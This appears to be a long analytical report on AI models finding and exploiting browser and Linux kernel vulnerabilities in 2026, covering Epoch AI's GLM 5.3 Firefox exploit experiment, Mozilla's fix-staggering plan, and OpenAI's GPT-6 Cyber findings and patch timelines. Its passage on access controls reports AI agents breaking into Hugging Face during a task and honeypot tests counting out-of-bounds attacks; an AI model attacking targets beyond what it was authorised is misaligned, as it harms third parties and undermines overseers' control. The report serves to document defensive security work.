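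An experiment by Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, provides more detailed evidence. They gave GLM 5.3 a version of Firefox, some simple tools and the information that was public when that version came out. The model had to build a web page that could read a file on a visitor's computer and send it to the attacker without the visitor doing anything more than opening the page. After an initial instruction the model worked alone, and KIberblick notes that it recognised by itself which code changes mattered for security.

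It succeeded against all six versions the researchers tried, from 156.0 to 158.0.1. Each successful attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The researchers allowed up to 48 hours, and the fastest attempt took 12. They had spent more than $100,000 in total, partly on building a realistic offline environment, so the first attack on a new target would cost much more than $1,000. After that investment, an attacker could repeat the work cheaply for each new version.

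All six versions came out after Mozilla had moved to the faster schedule, and three of them were updates between full releases. The new schedule therefore still left time for this kind of attack. An average wait of three and a half days is several times longer than 12 hours, and it doesn't include the time users take to install the update. Ament and colleagues concluded that even weekly updates might be too slow, though a shorter gap still gives attackers less time to use a finished exploit.

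The researchers worked offline and did not attack real users. Their success against Firefox doesn't imply success against other browsers, since similar attempts on Chrome failed after they had spent about $100,000 on computing. Most importantly for Mozilla, the attacks on the most recent versions needed more than a public fix. They also used a separate, unpublished vulnerability to get past Firefox's remaining protections. The researchers reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.

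Ament and colleagues refer to this second vulnerability in the singular, so the same bug probably helped the model against several versions. If so, the six successes were less independent than they look, and fixing that bug should have made the next attack harder. Holley's signs may not have come from Mozilla's own tests. Mozilla had received the bug report by the time it released Firefox 159, so he may have been thinking partly of the Epoch AI experiment, and the two accounts can't safely be counted as separate confirmations.

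Holley wrote in April that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). GLM 5.3 doesn't make him wrong, because Mozilla found and fixed the bugs first. But users who haven't installed a fix may be in more danger on the day Mozilla publishes it than on the day before, when fewer people knew about the bug.

### Holley's proposal to stagger the fixes

An attacker usually needs an exploit chain, with one bug for the content process and another for the sandbox. If Mozilla publishes fixes for both at about the same time, an attacker can learn both bugs from the public code. Holley's new idea, which Mozilla plans to adopt, is to sort fixes by the layer of defence they concern and release them so that the dangerous periods for different layers don't coincide. Ament and colleagues similarly advise software makers to avoid fixing vulnerabilities at the same time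 if an attacker could chain them together.

An example with invented numbers shows the effect. Bug A lets an attacker run code in the content process, and bug B lets the attacker escape the sandbox. Mozilla ships updates on days 8 and 15. Each fix becomes public three days before its update, to allow for testing, and most users install an update within three days.

| Event | Both fixes in one update | Fixes in separate updates |
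|---|---|---|
| Fix for bug A becomes public | Day 5 | Day 5 |
| Most users have the fix for A | Day 11 | Day 11 |
| Fix for bug B becomes public | Day 5 | Day 12 |
| Most users have the fix for B | Day 11 | Day 18 |
| Most users exposed to both published bugs | Days 5 to 11 | Never |

In the first case, an attacker has six days in which the public code points to both bugs and most users still have them. In the second, most users no longer have bug A by day 12, so an attacker who learns about bug B that day must find another way to run code in the content process, without help from a recent fix.

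That is harder than it used to be, because Mozilla has already searched the code with the strongest models it can get. An attacker would need a bug that those searches had missed or that Mozilla had found but not yet fixed. Staggering should therefore become more valuable as Mozilla's searches improve. But the Epoch AI experiment shows how it can fail. Firefox still had at least one such bug in October 2026, and the model was able to combine this unpublished bug with the public one. Staggering the fixes would not have taken the unpublished bug away.

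The scheme also delays some fixes. In the example, users get the fix for bug B on day 15 when they could have had it on day 8. The bug stays secret during that extra week, but an attacker who found it independently could use it for a week longer. Such a discovery is plausible because Mozilla had already noticed more duplicate reports as more people ran similar models on the same code. Antipov reports that Mozilla does not want the new scheme to slow down its bug fixing.

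If Mozilla keeps finding bugs of both kinds, the delay would affect many fixes. Mozilla could put fixes for the content process in one weekly update and fixes for the sandbox in the next. On the numbers above, the exposed periods would just avoid overlapping, with one ending on day 11 and the next starting on day 12. But each kind of fix would then go out every two weeks instead of every week. Mozilla could avoid some of these delays by separating only the fixes for bugs that an attacker could plausibly combine, if its engineers can tell which ones those are.

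This schedule depends on how quickly people update. If most users took ten days instead of three, they would not have the fix for bug A until day 18. Mozilla would then have to keep the fix for bug B private until day 19 and ship it on day 22, two weeks later than it could have. Faster updating or a shorter testing period would let Mozilla ship the fixes closer together, but browsers need several days of testing before a release, according to Holley's post.

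Staggering the fixes would only partly protect people who update late. Someone who installs nothing until day 20 would have both bugs unpatched for 15 days after their fixes were public if the fixes shipped in one update, and for eight days if they shipped separately, because the second fix is published on day 12. Someone who stays on an old version for months ends up with both bugs in either case.

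The scheme would take a lot of coordination. Engineers would have to decide which layer each bug belongs to, and some bugs may not fit neatly into one. Mozilla already has some of what it needs, because it labels sandbox escapes separately and its security team can hold back fixes for them until shortly before a release. The timing also has to work for the ESR versions, two of which got updates alongside Firefox 158.0.1, because a public fix in the main code can expose the same bug in older versions.

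Holley acknowledged that Mozilla would have to coordinate several development processes, and Mozilla has not announced when it will start staggering its fixes.

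## Autumn 2026: how GPT-6 Cyber found the 81 vulnerabilities

OpenAI was looking for bugs in Firefox months before it had GPT-6 Cyber. Using GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model, it found a flaw in Firefox's support for WebAssembly, a compact format for programs that web pages can run at close to the speed of ordinary software. Mozilla fixed the flaw two days before the Pwn2Own Berlin contest in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). At Pwn2Own, researchers win prizes for breaking into up-to-date software through vulnerabilities that its maker doesn't know about. Five of the six entries registered to attack Firefox withdrew after the fix.

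The timing suggests that the WebAssembly fix affected at least one of the five entries, but it doesn't show how many. An exploit chain fails if the browser maker fixes any one of the bugs it uses, and Mozilla had fixed 423 security bugs in April alone, so different fixes may have broken different entries. Contestants also withdraw for other reasons, such as an unreliable exploit. The withdrawals therefore don't establish that several skilled people independently found the same flaw as the model.

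Besides the Firefox vulnerabilities, OpenAI's researchers reported five exploitable bugs in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and more than ten in WebKit, the engine behind Apple's Safari. *Daybreak* (2026), OpenAI's June post about its programme for giving defenders access to security models and tools, says that the bottleneck used to be finding vulnerabilities and is now patching them. That probably matched the experience of Mozilla's engineers, who had spent the spring working long days on fixes.

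### From GPT-5.5-Cyber to GPT-6 Cyber

General-purpose models often refuse security work because a defender who wants to know whether a bug is dangerous may make the same request as an attacker who wants to exploit it. OpenAI first developed its cyber models partly to address this problem. The first preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber was mainly meant to refuse less often. The full version, released on 22 June, was also better at security work. It scored 85.6% on CyberGym, the benchmark of known vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used before it turned to Firefox, compared with 81.8% for the ordinary GPT-5.5.

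GPT-5.6-Cyber followed on 10 August. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) describes it as a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was then OpenAI's strongest general model for security work. Days earlier, OpenAI had announced a delay to its next general model, GPT-6 Astra, because of the hacking abilities it had shown in safety tests. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September but limited its most powerful security functions to a small group of trusted testers, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

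GPT-6 Cyber is a version of Astra trained further for authorised vulnerability research. In *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model*, Riley (2026) counts it as OpenAI's fourth security model of the year, the first being GPT-5.4-Cyber in April.

Much of GPT-6 Cyber's ability probably comes from GPT-6 Astra. Irregular, a company that tests the security abilities of AI models, compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. The tasks involved real software and hardware in which nobody had planted bugs.

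| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The older model did slightly better on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, so the labels may not match how difficult the tasks are for models, or there may be too few tasks for small differences to be meaningful. The gap between the two models is much larger than this difference. Some of the tasks require a model to discover a new vulnerability, which makes them closer to the Firefox work than a benchmark of known bugs would be.

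Irregular also compared Astra with GPT-6 Cyber. Riley reports that Irregular found the two broadly comparable, except that GPT-6 Cyber did better on long tasks with many steps. Finding bugs in a browser is such a task, since the model has to read code, identify a possible bug, build a test and often start again. The extra training could therefore matter more for Firefox than a general comparison suggests.

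### What the Firefox campaign produced

OpenAI's 5 November announcement, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a model trained to find and validate exploitable vulnerabilities within limits that researchers set. OpenAI's own researchers set those limits for the Firefox work. Riley calls the work an early research campaign, and 凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) calls it a targeted test, so the search of Firefox was deliberate.

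The model found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated high severity. It also showed that 30 known issues were more severe than previously thought. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says the model produced evidence and reproducible tests for the new vulnerabilities. These tests serve the same purpose as the test cases in Anthropic's February reports. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026) reports that Mozilla also received suggested fixes. Even a wrong fix can save an engineer time by showing which code the model identified as the likely cause. Someone who knows the code still has to review each fix.

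OpenAI could not easily have confirmed on its own that the 81 vulnerabilities were previously unknown, because outsiders can't read restricted Bugzilla entries. A bug that looks new to them may have been on Mozilla's list for weeks. Mozilla can compare a report with all its records, and the claim that the bugs were new is presumably based on that comparison.

Firefox had also been searched unusually thoroughly by then. 凤凰网 notes that earlier AI models had checked it, and Mozilla had been running its own pipeline since the spring. Finding 81 serious new bugs is therefore more impressive than finding the same number in code that hadn't been searched. But earlier models didn't necessarily miss these bugs. Mozilla searched selected areas, and its developers change Firefox every day, so some of the bugs may have been in files that no model had examined or in code that was only a few weeks old.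 Determining which bugs earlier models missed would require knowing when each one entered the code and which searches had covered it since.

### Why it matters to re-rate a known bug

The 30 re-rated issues have received less attention than the 81 new ones. They deserve more, because a severity rating determines much of what happens to a bug. Mozilla's older guidance sets a six-week limit for fixing high-severity bugs. Lower-rated bugs can wait longer, and probably will in a year with hundreds of serious ones. The rating also affects whether release managers copy a fix to the ESR versions or rush out an update.

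Mozilla's engineers rate bugs mostly by the type of crash, which sometimes leads them to rate a bug too low. Suppose an engineer rates a memory error as moderate because a page can apparently trigger it only if the user has switched on an unusual setting. If a model then builds an ordinary page that triggers the same error with the default settings, the bug meets the criteria for a high rating.

The problem is worse if nobody had recognised the issue as a security bug at all. Its Bugzilla entry would then probably be public, and an attacker who understood its importance wouldn't have to search for a vulnerability. Developers may also have fixed the issue as an ordinary bug in the main code but not in the ESR versions, which often don't receive such fixes. A higher rating would give them a reason to copy the fix to those versions.

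OpenAI has not said how many of the 30 fit any of these descriptions, or what their old and new ratings were. It attributes the ratings of the 81 new vulnerabilities to Mozilla, but presents the new ratings of the 30 as the model's finding. Mozilla may well have agreed with those new ratings, but OpenAI's wording doesn't confirm it.

It is also unclear how the model came to work on them. OpenAI may have given it a list of known issues and asked how bad each one was. Or the model may have found the bugs by itself, and Mozilla's engineers then noticed during triage that they already had an entry for each. Its reports would then be duplicates, but useful ones because they had stronger evidence than the existing entries. Either way, the 30 bugs were already known, so it would be a mistake to add them to the 81 and count 111 new vulnerabilities.

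OpenAI reported only increases in severity. The same method could in principle show that some bugs are less dangerous than their rating, which would help Mozilla decide what to fix first. That evidence would be much weaker than a working test, which proves that a bug can cause a particular kind of harm, because a failed attempt may only mean that the model wasn't good enough.

### What OpenAI has not published about the Firefox work

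Most of the method is not public. OpenAI has not said how much the Firefox campaign cost, how long it ran, how many reports Mozilla rejected, or how many hours OpenAI's researchers spent choosing parts of the code, checking the model's output and preparing the reports.

The published figures leave out the number of rejected reports, which matters most to anyone who would have to read them. They also leave out any new vulnerabilities that Mozilla rated moderate or low. In February, Mozilla rated 14 of Anthropic's 112 reports high, or one in eight. At that rate, 81 high-severity bugs would have taken about 650 reports. GPT-6 Cyber is a much newer model and probably did far better, but from the published figures, the total could be 90 reports or several times that.

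Without a figure for human effort, it's hard to say how much of the work the model did. Researchers may have pointed it at components with a history of sandbox escapes, or discarded many of its reports before Mozilla saw them, which would make the results look cleaner than they were. Neither would be improper, and Mozilla's engineers do both in their own pipeline. But if the researchers did either, another software maker couldn't expect the same results from the model alone.

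### The Linux kernel study

OpenAI published much more about a similar project on Linux. *A thousand fewer paths to root*, dated 4 November, describes a search of the Linux kernel for local privilege escalation vulnerabilities. The kernel is the core of the operating system, which manages memory and hardware and controls what each program may do. Local privilege escalation vulnerabilities let someone who can already run a program with limited rights on a computer take full control of it (root access).

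Such bugs matter for browser security too, because an attacker can use one as the second step in an exploit chain. Many kernel bugs would be useless for this, because the sandbox also restricts which parts of the kernel a content process can reach.

OpenAI built an automated pipeline for the search. Its discovery stage uses two kinds of agents (copies of a model that work independently with tools). OpenAI calls them scouts and analysts, so the scouts probably pick out suspicious code and the analysts study it closely. The pipeline then validates each suspected vulnerability, assesses whether an attacker could exploit it, and generates a patch. The process is similar to Mozilla's own method for Firefox. The main addition is the exploitability assessment, which Mozilla generally skips.

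In this study, GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities and developed working exploits for 948 of them, or 55%. The other 776 could be bugs that nobody can use to gain root access, or bugs that can be exploited but that this model failed to exploit. The model reproduced the vulnerabilities in isolated environments, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI generates 948 root exploits on Linux for US$ 1.2 million* (2026).

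News reports described the 948 Linux kernel vulnerabilities differently. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, counts exploits, while Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel security issues*, emphasises the patches. OpenAI's study shows that its pipeline both validated the 948 vulnerabilities and generated patches for them, so the number refers to one set of vulnerabilities, each with a working exploit and a proposed patch. "Patched" is too strong a word, because a proposed patch protects nobody until the kernel's maintainers have accepted it and users have installed the result. OpenAI reports that the maintainers are moving quickly.

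Fadilpašić reports that people were already publicly discussing a third of the 948 Linux vulnerabilities, which would be roughly 316. The Linux total therefore isn't directly comparable to the Firefox total, which covers only previously unknown bugs.

The run cost $1.2 million at the prices OpenAI charges for using its models through its programming interface (API). Radar Digital gives an average of $1,279 per exploit, which is the cost of the whole run, including searches that found nothing, divided by the number of successful exploits. Dividing by the 1,724 reproduced vulnerabilities instead gives about $700 each. Neither figure includes the salaries of the people who built the pipeline or the time of the maintainers who review the patches.

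At the Linux figure of $700 each, finding 81 vulnerabilities would cost about $57,000. OpenAI could easily have spent several times more or less than this on Firefox. Others had already searched the browser for months, so the remaining bugs should take longer to find, which would raise the cost. But the Linux figure includes writing exploits, which OpenAI may have skipped for most of the Firefox bugs.

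The study also compared GPT-6 Cyber with GPT-5.6 Sol using the same harness, which the Firefox campaign did not do. GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 Linux vulnerabilities, and GPT-6 Cyber exploited 5.7 times as many. Because the tools were the same, the increase is good evidence of a better model. Anthropic's and Mozilla's results from the spring don't allow such a comparison.

It is less clear why GPT-6 Cyber did better. It is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol and was specially trained for security, while Sol is a general-purpose model. GPT-5.6-Cyber would have been a closer comparison. If Sol refused some requests to write exploits, part of the gap would reflect those refusals rather than its ability.

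| | Firefox | Linux kernel |
|---|---|---|
| Main results | 81 new high-severity vulnerabilities and 30 known issues shown to be more severe | 1,724 vulnerabilities reproduced |
| Working exploits | No figure published | 948 |
| Patches | Suggested fixes, number not published | 948 generated |
| Earlier model in the same harness | No figure published | 166 exploits by GPT-5.6 Sol |
| Cost | Not published | $1.2 million in API use |

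The 81 Firefox findings are more like the 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities that were reproduced than the 948 that were exploited. OpenAI describes evidence and reproducible tests for Firefox, which show that a bug is real, and Mozilla doesn't require a working exploit for a high rating. In the Linux study, 55% of the reproduced vulnerabilities were exploited, but that would be a poor estimate for Firefox, where an attacker usually needs more than one bug.

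### What ExploitGym measures

OpenAI also reported the model's score on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into a working exploit. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, created the benchmark with OpenAI and other AI companies.

| Model | When OpenAI reported the score | ExploitGym score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | June 2026 | 25.95% |
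| GPT-5.5-Cyber | June 2026 | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | November 2026 | 32.1% |
| GPT-6 Cyber | November 2026 | 48.5% |

GPT-6 Cyber scored 16.4 percentage points higher than GPT-5.6-Cyber on ExploitGym, a relative increase of 51%. 凤凰网 presents the 51% in its headline as an improvement in finding vulnerabilities, but ExploitGym tasks specify which vulnerability to use. A model could therefore improve a great deal on this benchmark without getting any better at finding bugs like the 81 in Firefox.

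A new test is closer to that search, since it requires models to find flaws in web applications without their source code. GPT-6 Cyber scored 40.3% on it, and Astra, which lacks the special training, scored 32.0%. Even this test is an imperfect guide to Firefox, because Firefox's source code is public.

In the table, GPT-5.6-Cyber scores 32.1%, below its predecessor's 39.5%. The difference more likely comes from OpenAI running the benchmark differently in June and November than from the newer model being worse. A newer model can be worse at a particular task, but a drop of more than seven points would be odd for one that OpenAI introduced as an advance.

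The June and November tests may have differed in several ways. When OpenAI introduced the GPT-5.6 models, it reported that their cyber results improved with more reasoning, the work a model does before it answers. A higher reasoning setting in June would therefore have raised the score even if the model was the same. The tasks may also have changed. OpenAI described the goal in June as running code without authorisation, while 凤凰网 reported that the model in the November test attacked a vulnerability on a remote system, which could be harder. Different time limits or numbers of attempts would also affect the score.

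It is therefore safer to compare only scores from the same month. A reader who compared the June and November figures directly would conclude that OpenAI's security models got worse after GPT-5.5-Cyber and then improved to nine points above it, but the real gain could be considerably larger.

### Who may use GPT-6 Cyber

OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a small number of approved customers because it was concerned that attackers could use the model to make cyberattacks much more powerful, according to Shao (2026) in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*. OpenAI rates the model's security abilities as Critical, the highest level in its risk framework.

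The first customers all belong to Daybreak Red, one of two access tiers that OpenAI introduced in August in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Daybreak Red is for authorised offensive work, such as penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to break into its systems and report how they did it. The other tier, Daybreak Blue, is for defensive work. Customers use GPT-6 Cyber through the API or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. By default, API requests must come from networks that OpenAI has approved, so a stolen password alone should not be enough to use the model.

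Screening customers doesn't prevent the model itself from attacking something it shouldn't. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's test environments broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while working on a task. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to attack only the targets a researcher has authorised, and tested it with a version of ExploitGym that contains a honeypot. The model gets a difficult task, with other services nearby as bait that are easy to break into but off limits.

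Without any special safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Over 1,000 such runs, the older model would attack something off limits about 55 times and the newer one less than once on average. With the instructions, OpenAI observed no violations. The results are encouraging, but 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI also used a honeypot modelled on the Hugging Face incident in training. If the training and the test were similar, the score may be a poor guide to how the model behaves in situations that tempt it differently.

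OpenAI plans to give all Daybreak Red customers access to GPT-6 Cyber within weeks of the launch, and is opening GPT-5.6-Cyber to all of them in the meantime. Operators of critical infrastructure get their own Daybreak Red group. OpenAI is also expanding Daybreak Blue, giving more organisations and individual security researchers early access to Astra. Irregular's results suggest that Astra is not far behind GPT-6 Cyber, the model used to search Firefox.

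## From October 2026: how Mozilla triaged the reports and shipped fixes

Mozilla had probably been shipping fixes for the 81 vulnerabilities for more than three weeks when OpenAI announced them on 5 November. OpenAI didn't list the bugs or say when Mozilla received the reports. The exact dates are in Bugzilla entries that are still private, so the best evidence is the reporter credits in Mozilla's security advisories.

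### When the reports arrived

Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 158* (2026), dated 13 October, has at least six entries that credit "Amy Burnett of OpenAI". Mozilla must have received those reports early enough to confirm the bugs and write, review and test the fixes before that date. If they belong to the 81, OpenAI's campaign had begun by early October.

Bugzilla numbers bugs in the order people report them. Two of the six bug numbers are two apart, and the other four are about 900 numbers later, within a span of twelve. OpenAI therefore seems to have filed these reports in small groups, perhaps on two different days.

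Mozilla fixed the six faster than at least one older bug. The Android graphics bug it fixed in Firefox 160.0.1 has a lower bug number than any of the six, so somebody filed it earlier, but Mozilla didn't release the fix until 17 November, five weeks after Firefox 158. That bug may have been harder to fix, or Mozilla may have recognised only later that it affected security. With a similar delay, some bugs that OpenAI reported in October could easily have missed both of that month's full releases.

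Mozilla's own records show that it rated all six high, which partly supports OpenAI's statement that Mozilla gave all 81 that rating. Mozilla's security staff gave few details in public. Braun and Kerschbaumer wrote on 2 November that Mozilla continues to use the most advanced language models to find and fix security bugs, but they mentioned neither OpenAI nor a large batch of reports from outside.

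### The OpenAI entries in Firefox 158

The advisory gives the type of bug and the component for each of the six.

| Component | Type of bug | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript engine | Incorrect boundary conditions | 2 |
| JavaScript engine, JIT compiler | Incorrect boundary conditions | 1 |
| JavaScript engine, JIT compiler | Miscompilation | 1 |
| WebAssembly | Miscompilation | 1 |
| Layout, text and fonts | Integer overflow | 1 |

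Five of the six are in the parts of Firefox that run programs from web pages. To run them quickly, Firefox uses a just-in-time (JIT) compiler, which translates code into processor instructions while the page is open. The compiler leaves out safety checks it has determined are unnecessary. In a miscompilation, it produces instructions that don't do what the original program should do, which can leave out a check that was needed. "Incorrect boundary conditions" means the code gets the limits of some data wrong, so it may read or write outside them. In an integer overflow, a calculation gives a number too large for the space reserved for it, so the program keeps a wrong, often much smaller, number. This is dangerous if the program uses that number to decide how much memory to reserve.

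Code for running web programs and laying out text works mainly inside the content process, so bugs like these would normally be the first step in an exploit chain. None of the six has "sandbox escape" in its title. Four other entries among the first 20 in the advisory do, and all four credit Mozilla. This fits Mozilla's pipeline, which lets a model start as if an attacker had already taken over a content process. But six bugs are too few to show what GPT-6 Cyber is good at, and one researcher's choice of components could explain the pattern.

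Of those first 20 entries, all rated high, nine credit Mozilla, six credit OpenAI and five credit other researchers, so several groups were finding serious bugs at the same time. eSecurity Planet's *Firefox 158 Patches 77 Flaws, Including Sandbox Escapes* (2026) puts the total for the whole release at 77.

A credit to OpenAI doesn't prove that GPT-6 Cyber found the bug. Mozilla (2026) credited Burnett in a July advisory for reporting an integer overflow in WebAssembly and a miscompilation in the JIT compiler. OpenAI had not yet released GPT-6 Astra, the model GPT-6 Cyber is based on, so an older model or Burnett herself may have found those two. The six bugs in Firefox 158 are of similar kinds and mostly in the same components. They probably belong to the 81, given their timing, but they could have come from a continuation of the earlier work.

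### What Firefox 159 contained

Firefox 159 is the release most likely to contain fixes for a large part of the batch. According to its release notes, quoted in News Wire's *Firefox 159 scroll-driven animations and 167 security fixes* (2026), Mozilla "first offered" it to ordinary users on 27 October, nine days before OpenAI's announcement. People who updated promptly therefore had these fixes before the news reached potential attackers.

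Most of the 167 vulnerabilities in the advisory for Firefox 159 involved memory errors such as buffer overflows and use-after-frees, according to OpenNET's *Релиз Firefox 159* (2026). Security NEXT also highlights three high-severity bugs in the navigation, form-handling and networking code that could let an attacker bypass the sandbox.

The headline of TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026) credits OpenAI's AI with finding all 167 flaws fixed in the release. The article itself, based on a report by another Brazilian site, TudoCelular, says only that OpenAI's tools found dozens of them.

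The headline is also hard to reconcile with OpenAI's own figures. If all 81 vulnerabilities had been in Firefox 159, they would have made up 75% of its 108 high-severity entries and 49% of the whole list, leaving 86 entries (27 high, 52 moderate and seven low) unaccounted for. OpenAI may also have reported some less serious bugs, since its total covers only high-severity ones. But for the headline to be right, OpenAI would have had to find all 86 of the others too, and then announce fewer than half of the bugs it found.

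The 81 bugs probably make up less than 75% of the high-severity entries for Firefox 159. If they include the six bugs fixed in Firefox 158, at most 75 were left for Firefox 159, or 69% of its high-severity entries. Some of those 75 may have been fixed in later releases, which would lower the share further.

TecStudio's "dozens" appeared on 29 October, a week before OpenAI announced anything, so the figure presumably comes from someone who read the credits in Mozilla's advisory. If "dozens" means at least 24, and all of these bugs were high-severity and part of the batch, Mozilla had fixed at least 30 of the 81 by 27 October, including the six in Firefox 158.

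The unusually large size of Firefox 159 also suggests that it included fixes for much of OpenAI's batch. Firefox 158 fixed 77 vulnerabilities and Firefox 160 fixed 99, while Firefox 159 fixed 167, which is 79 more than the average of the other two. That difference is close to 81, but the match is probably partly a coincidence, because Firefox 158 included fixes for at least some of OpenAI's reports and the number of fixes varies between releases for many reasons.

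### Later releases and the total of 81

Mozilla's *Security Vulnerabilities fixed in Firefox 159.0.1* (2026) lists only one vulnerability, a boundary error in the code that lays out text and boxes on a page. Firefox 160 followed on 10 November as planned, and 窓の杜's *Mozilla、「Firefox 160」を正式リリース* (2026) reports that it included 99 fixes. Mozilla released Firefox 161 on 24 November, and Firefox 162 is due on 8 December under the two-week schedule.

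The table brings these figures together. A question mark stands for a number that remains to be established.

| Version | Date | Vulnerabilities fixed | Rated high | Credited to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 158 | 13 October | 77 | at least 20 | at least 6 |
| 158.0.1 | 20 October | ? | ? | ? |
| 159 | 27 October | 167 | 108 | "dozens" (TecStudio) |
| 159.0.1 | 3 November | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 160 | 10 November | 99 | ? | ? |
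| 160.0.1 | 17 November | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 161 | 24 November | ? | ? | ? |

Mozilla fixed 346 vulnerabilities in the five releases with known totals. Even if these included all 81 found with GPT-6 Cyber, the 81 would make up less than a quarter of the fixes.

Only six of the 81 vulnerabilities can be matched to particular advisory entries with any confidence, and those matches assume that Burnett's October reports came from the GPT-6 Cyber campaign. The other 75 could be further down the list for Firefox 158, in Firefox 159, 160 or 161, or still waiting for a fix. The three entries for Firefox 159.0.1 and 160.0.1 all credit Mozilla, so they add no matches. Counting the OpenAI credits in the public advisories for Firefox 159, 160 and 161 would considerably reduce the number left unmatched.

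Even a complete count might not come to 81. Mozilla credits reporters under the names they choose, so a search for "OpenAI" would miss a colleague of Burnett's who appears only under a personal name. It would also include bugs that OpenAI found with older models, like those in July.

Duplicates are another possible reason. If two of OpenAI's test cases crash Firefox in different places but one faulty line causes both crashes, Mozilla might fix the line once and publish one entry. With five such pairs among 81 reports, the advisories would contain 76 entries. OpenAI may have removed duplicates before it announced its total, but it hasn't explained how it counted.

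Some of the bugs may never appear in an advisory for a general release, so the advisories may never fully account for OpenAI's total. For example, if a developer introduced a bug in Nightly in September and GPT-6 Cyber found it before the code reached ordinary users, Mozilla could rate it high and fix it without listing it in an advisory.

Other fixes may not be out yet. Mozilla must have received and rated all 81 by 5 November, so its six-week limit for high-severity bugs would run out by 17 December at the latest. Mozilla could still have a few unfixed bugs in early December without missing that target.

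Once Mozilla opens the Bugzilla entries, probably from April 2027, they should show when OpenAI filed each report, how long triage took and when Mozilla added the fix to the code. They might also record which model found each bug.

### Fixes for the ESR versions

In this period Mozilla maintained two ESR versions and updated both alongside every full release. ESR 153 is based on a version of Firefox from the summer of 2026. ESR 115 is based on one from July 2023, and Mozilla supports it mainly for people whose old versions of Windows or macOS can't run a newer Firefox.

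| Date | Firefox | ESR 153 | ESR 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 October | 158 | 153.5 | 115.43 |
| 20 October | 158.0.1 | 153.5.1 | 115.43.1 |
| 27 October | 159 | 153.6 | 115.44 |
| 3 November | 159.0.1 | none | none |
| 10 November | 160 | 153.7 | 115.45 |
| 17 November | 160.0.1 | none | none |
| 24 November | 161 | 153.8 | 115.46 |

An ESR update doesn't contain all the fixes in the full release that comes out the same day. CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans les produits Mozilla* (2026), a notice from the French government's computer emergency team, lists Firefox before 158, ESR before 153.5 and ESR before 115.43 as affected. The listing means that each had at least one of the vulnerabilities, but not necessarily all of them, so it doesn't show which of OpenAI's six bugs were in the older code.

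The most common reason to leave a fix out of an ESR version is that the older code never had the bug. A bug introduced in August 2026 can't be in ESR 153 unless someone later copied the faulty change into it. ESR 115 is missing three years of changes, so it should be free of many recent bugs, including those in JIT code that Mozilla has rewritten since. But a bug from 2010 is probably in both ESR versions.

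A bug can also be in the older code but out of an attacker's reach. Firefox 159 was the first version to switch on scroll-driven animations by default, a feature that moves parts of a page as the user scrolls. Suppose GPT-6 Cyber had found a memory error in that feature. If ESR 153 contains the same code but leaves it switched off, a web page couldn't trigger the error there unless the user had turned the feature on. Mozilla could then treat the bug as less urgent in ESR 153, although it would be serious in Firefox 159.

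The smaller November updates had no ESR counterparts. CERT-FR's *Vulnérabilité dans Mozilla Firefox* (2026) lists only the regular version of Firefox as affected by the bug fixed in 159.0.1, and CERT-FR's *Multiples vulnérabilités dans Mozilla Firefox* (2026) does the same for the two bugs fixed in 160.0.1. One of those two affects only Android, for which Mozilla doesn't make an ESR version. The other bug in 160.0.1 and the one in 159.0.1 were probably in code newer than the ESR versions, since Mozilla could have released ESR updates in those weeks, as it did on 20 October. But Mozilla may have held an ESR fix for the next scheduled update, and CERT-FR's notices aren't an independent check because they rely on Mozilla's advisories.

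### Known attacks and what users had to do

There is no sign that attackers used any of the 81 bugs before Mozilla fixed them, though the evidence is indirect. Mozilla normally rates a bug critical if it knows of attacks, but the highest rating in the advisories for Firefox 158, 159, 159.0.1 and 160.0.1 was high, so it apparently knew of no attacks on these bugs when it published the fixes. It could have missed a careful attacker, and it might not hear about someone who studied a fix afterwards and attacked people who had not updated.

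In Firefox 159, Mozilla fixed a use-after-free in the JavaScript engine's garbage collector, which frees memory that JavaScript programs no longer need. More than three weeks later, on 19 November, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-118007* (2026), a page from a company that tracks vulnerabilities, still described the bug as not known to be exploited. It is unclear whether this bug is one of OpenAI's 81.

The same page shows how severity labels can confuse administrators. It describes a group of Firefox bugs as critical, but gives this one 8.8 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which counts as high. Mozilla rated nothing in Firefox 159 critical. CVSS uses different criteria from Mozilla's ratings, so a "critical" label on a tracking site doesn't mean that Mozilla has seen an attack.

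Users had to install the updates and restart the browser. Firefox normally downloads new versions automatically, but the old code keeps running until the restart, so someone who leaves the browser open for weeks may still be exposed. The "About Firefox" window shows the version in use and checks for a newer one. CERT-FR offers no alternative to installing Mozilla's fixes.

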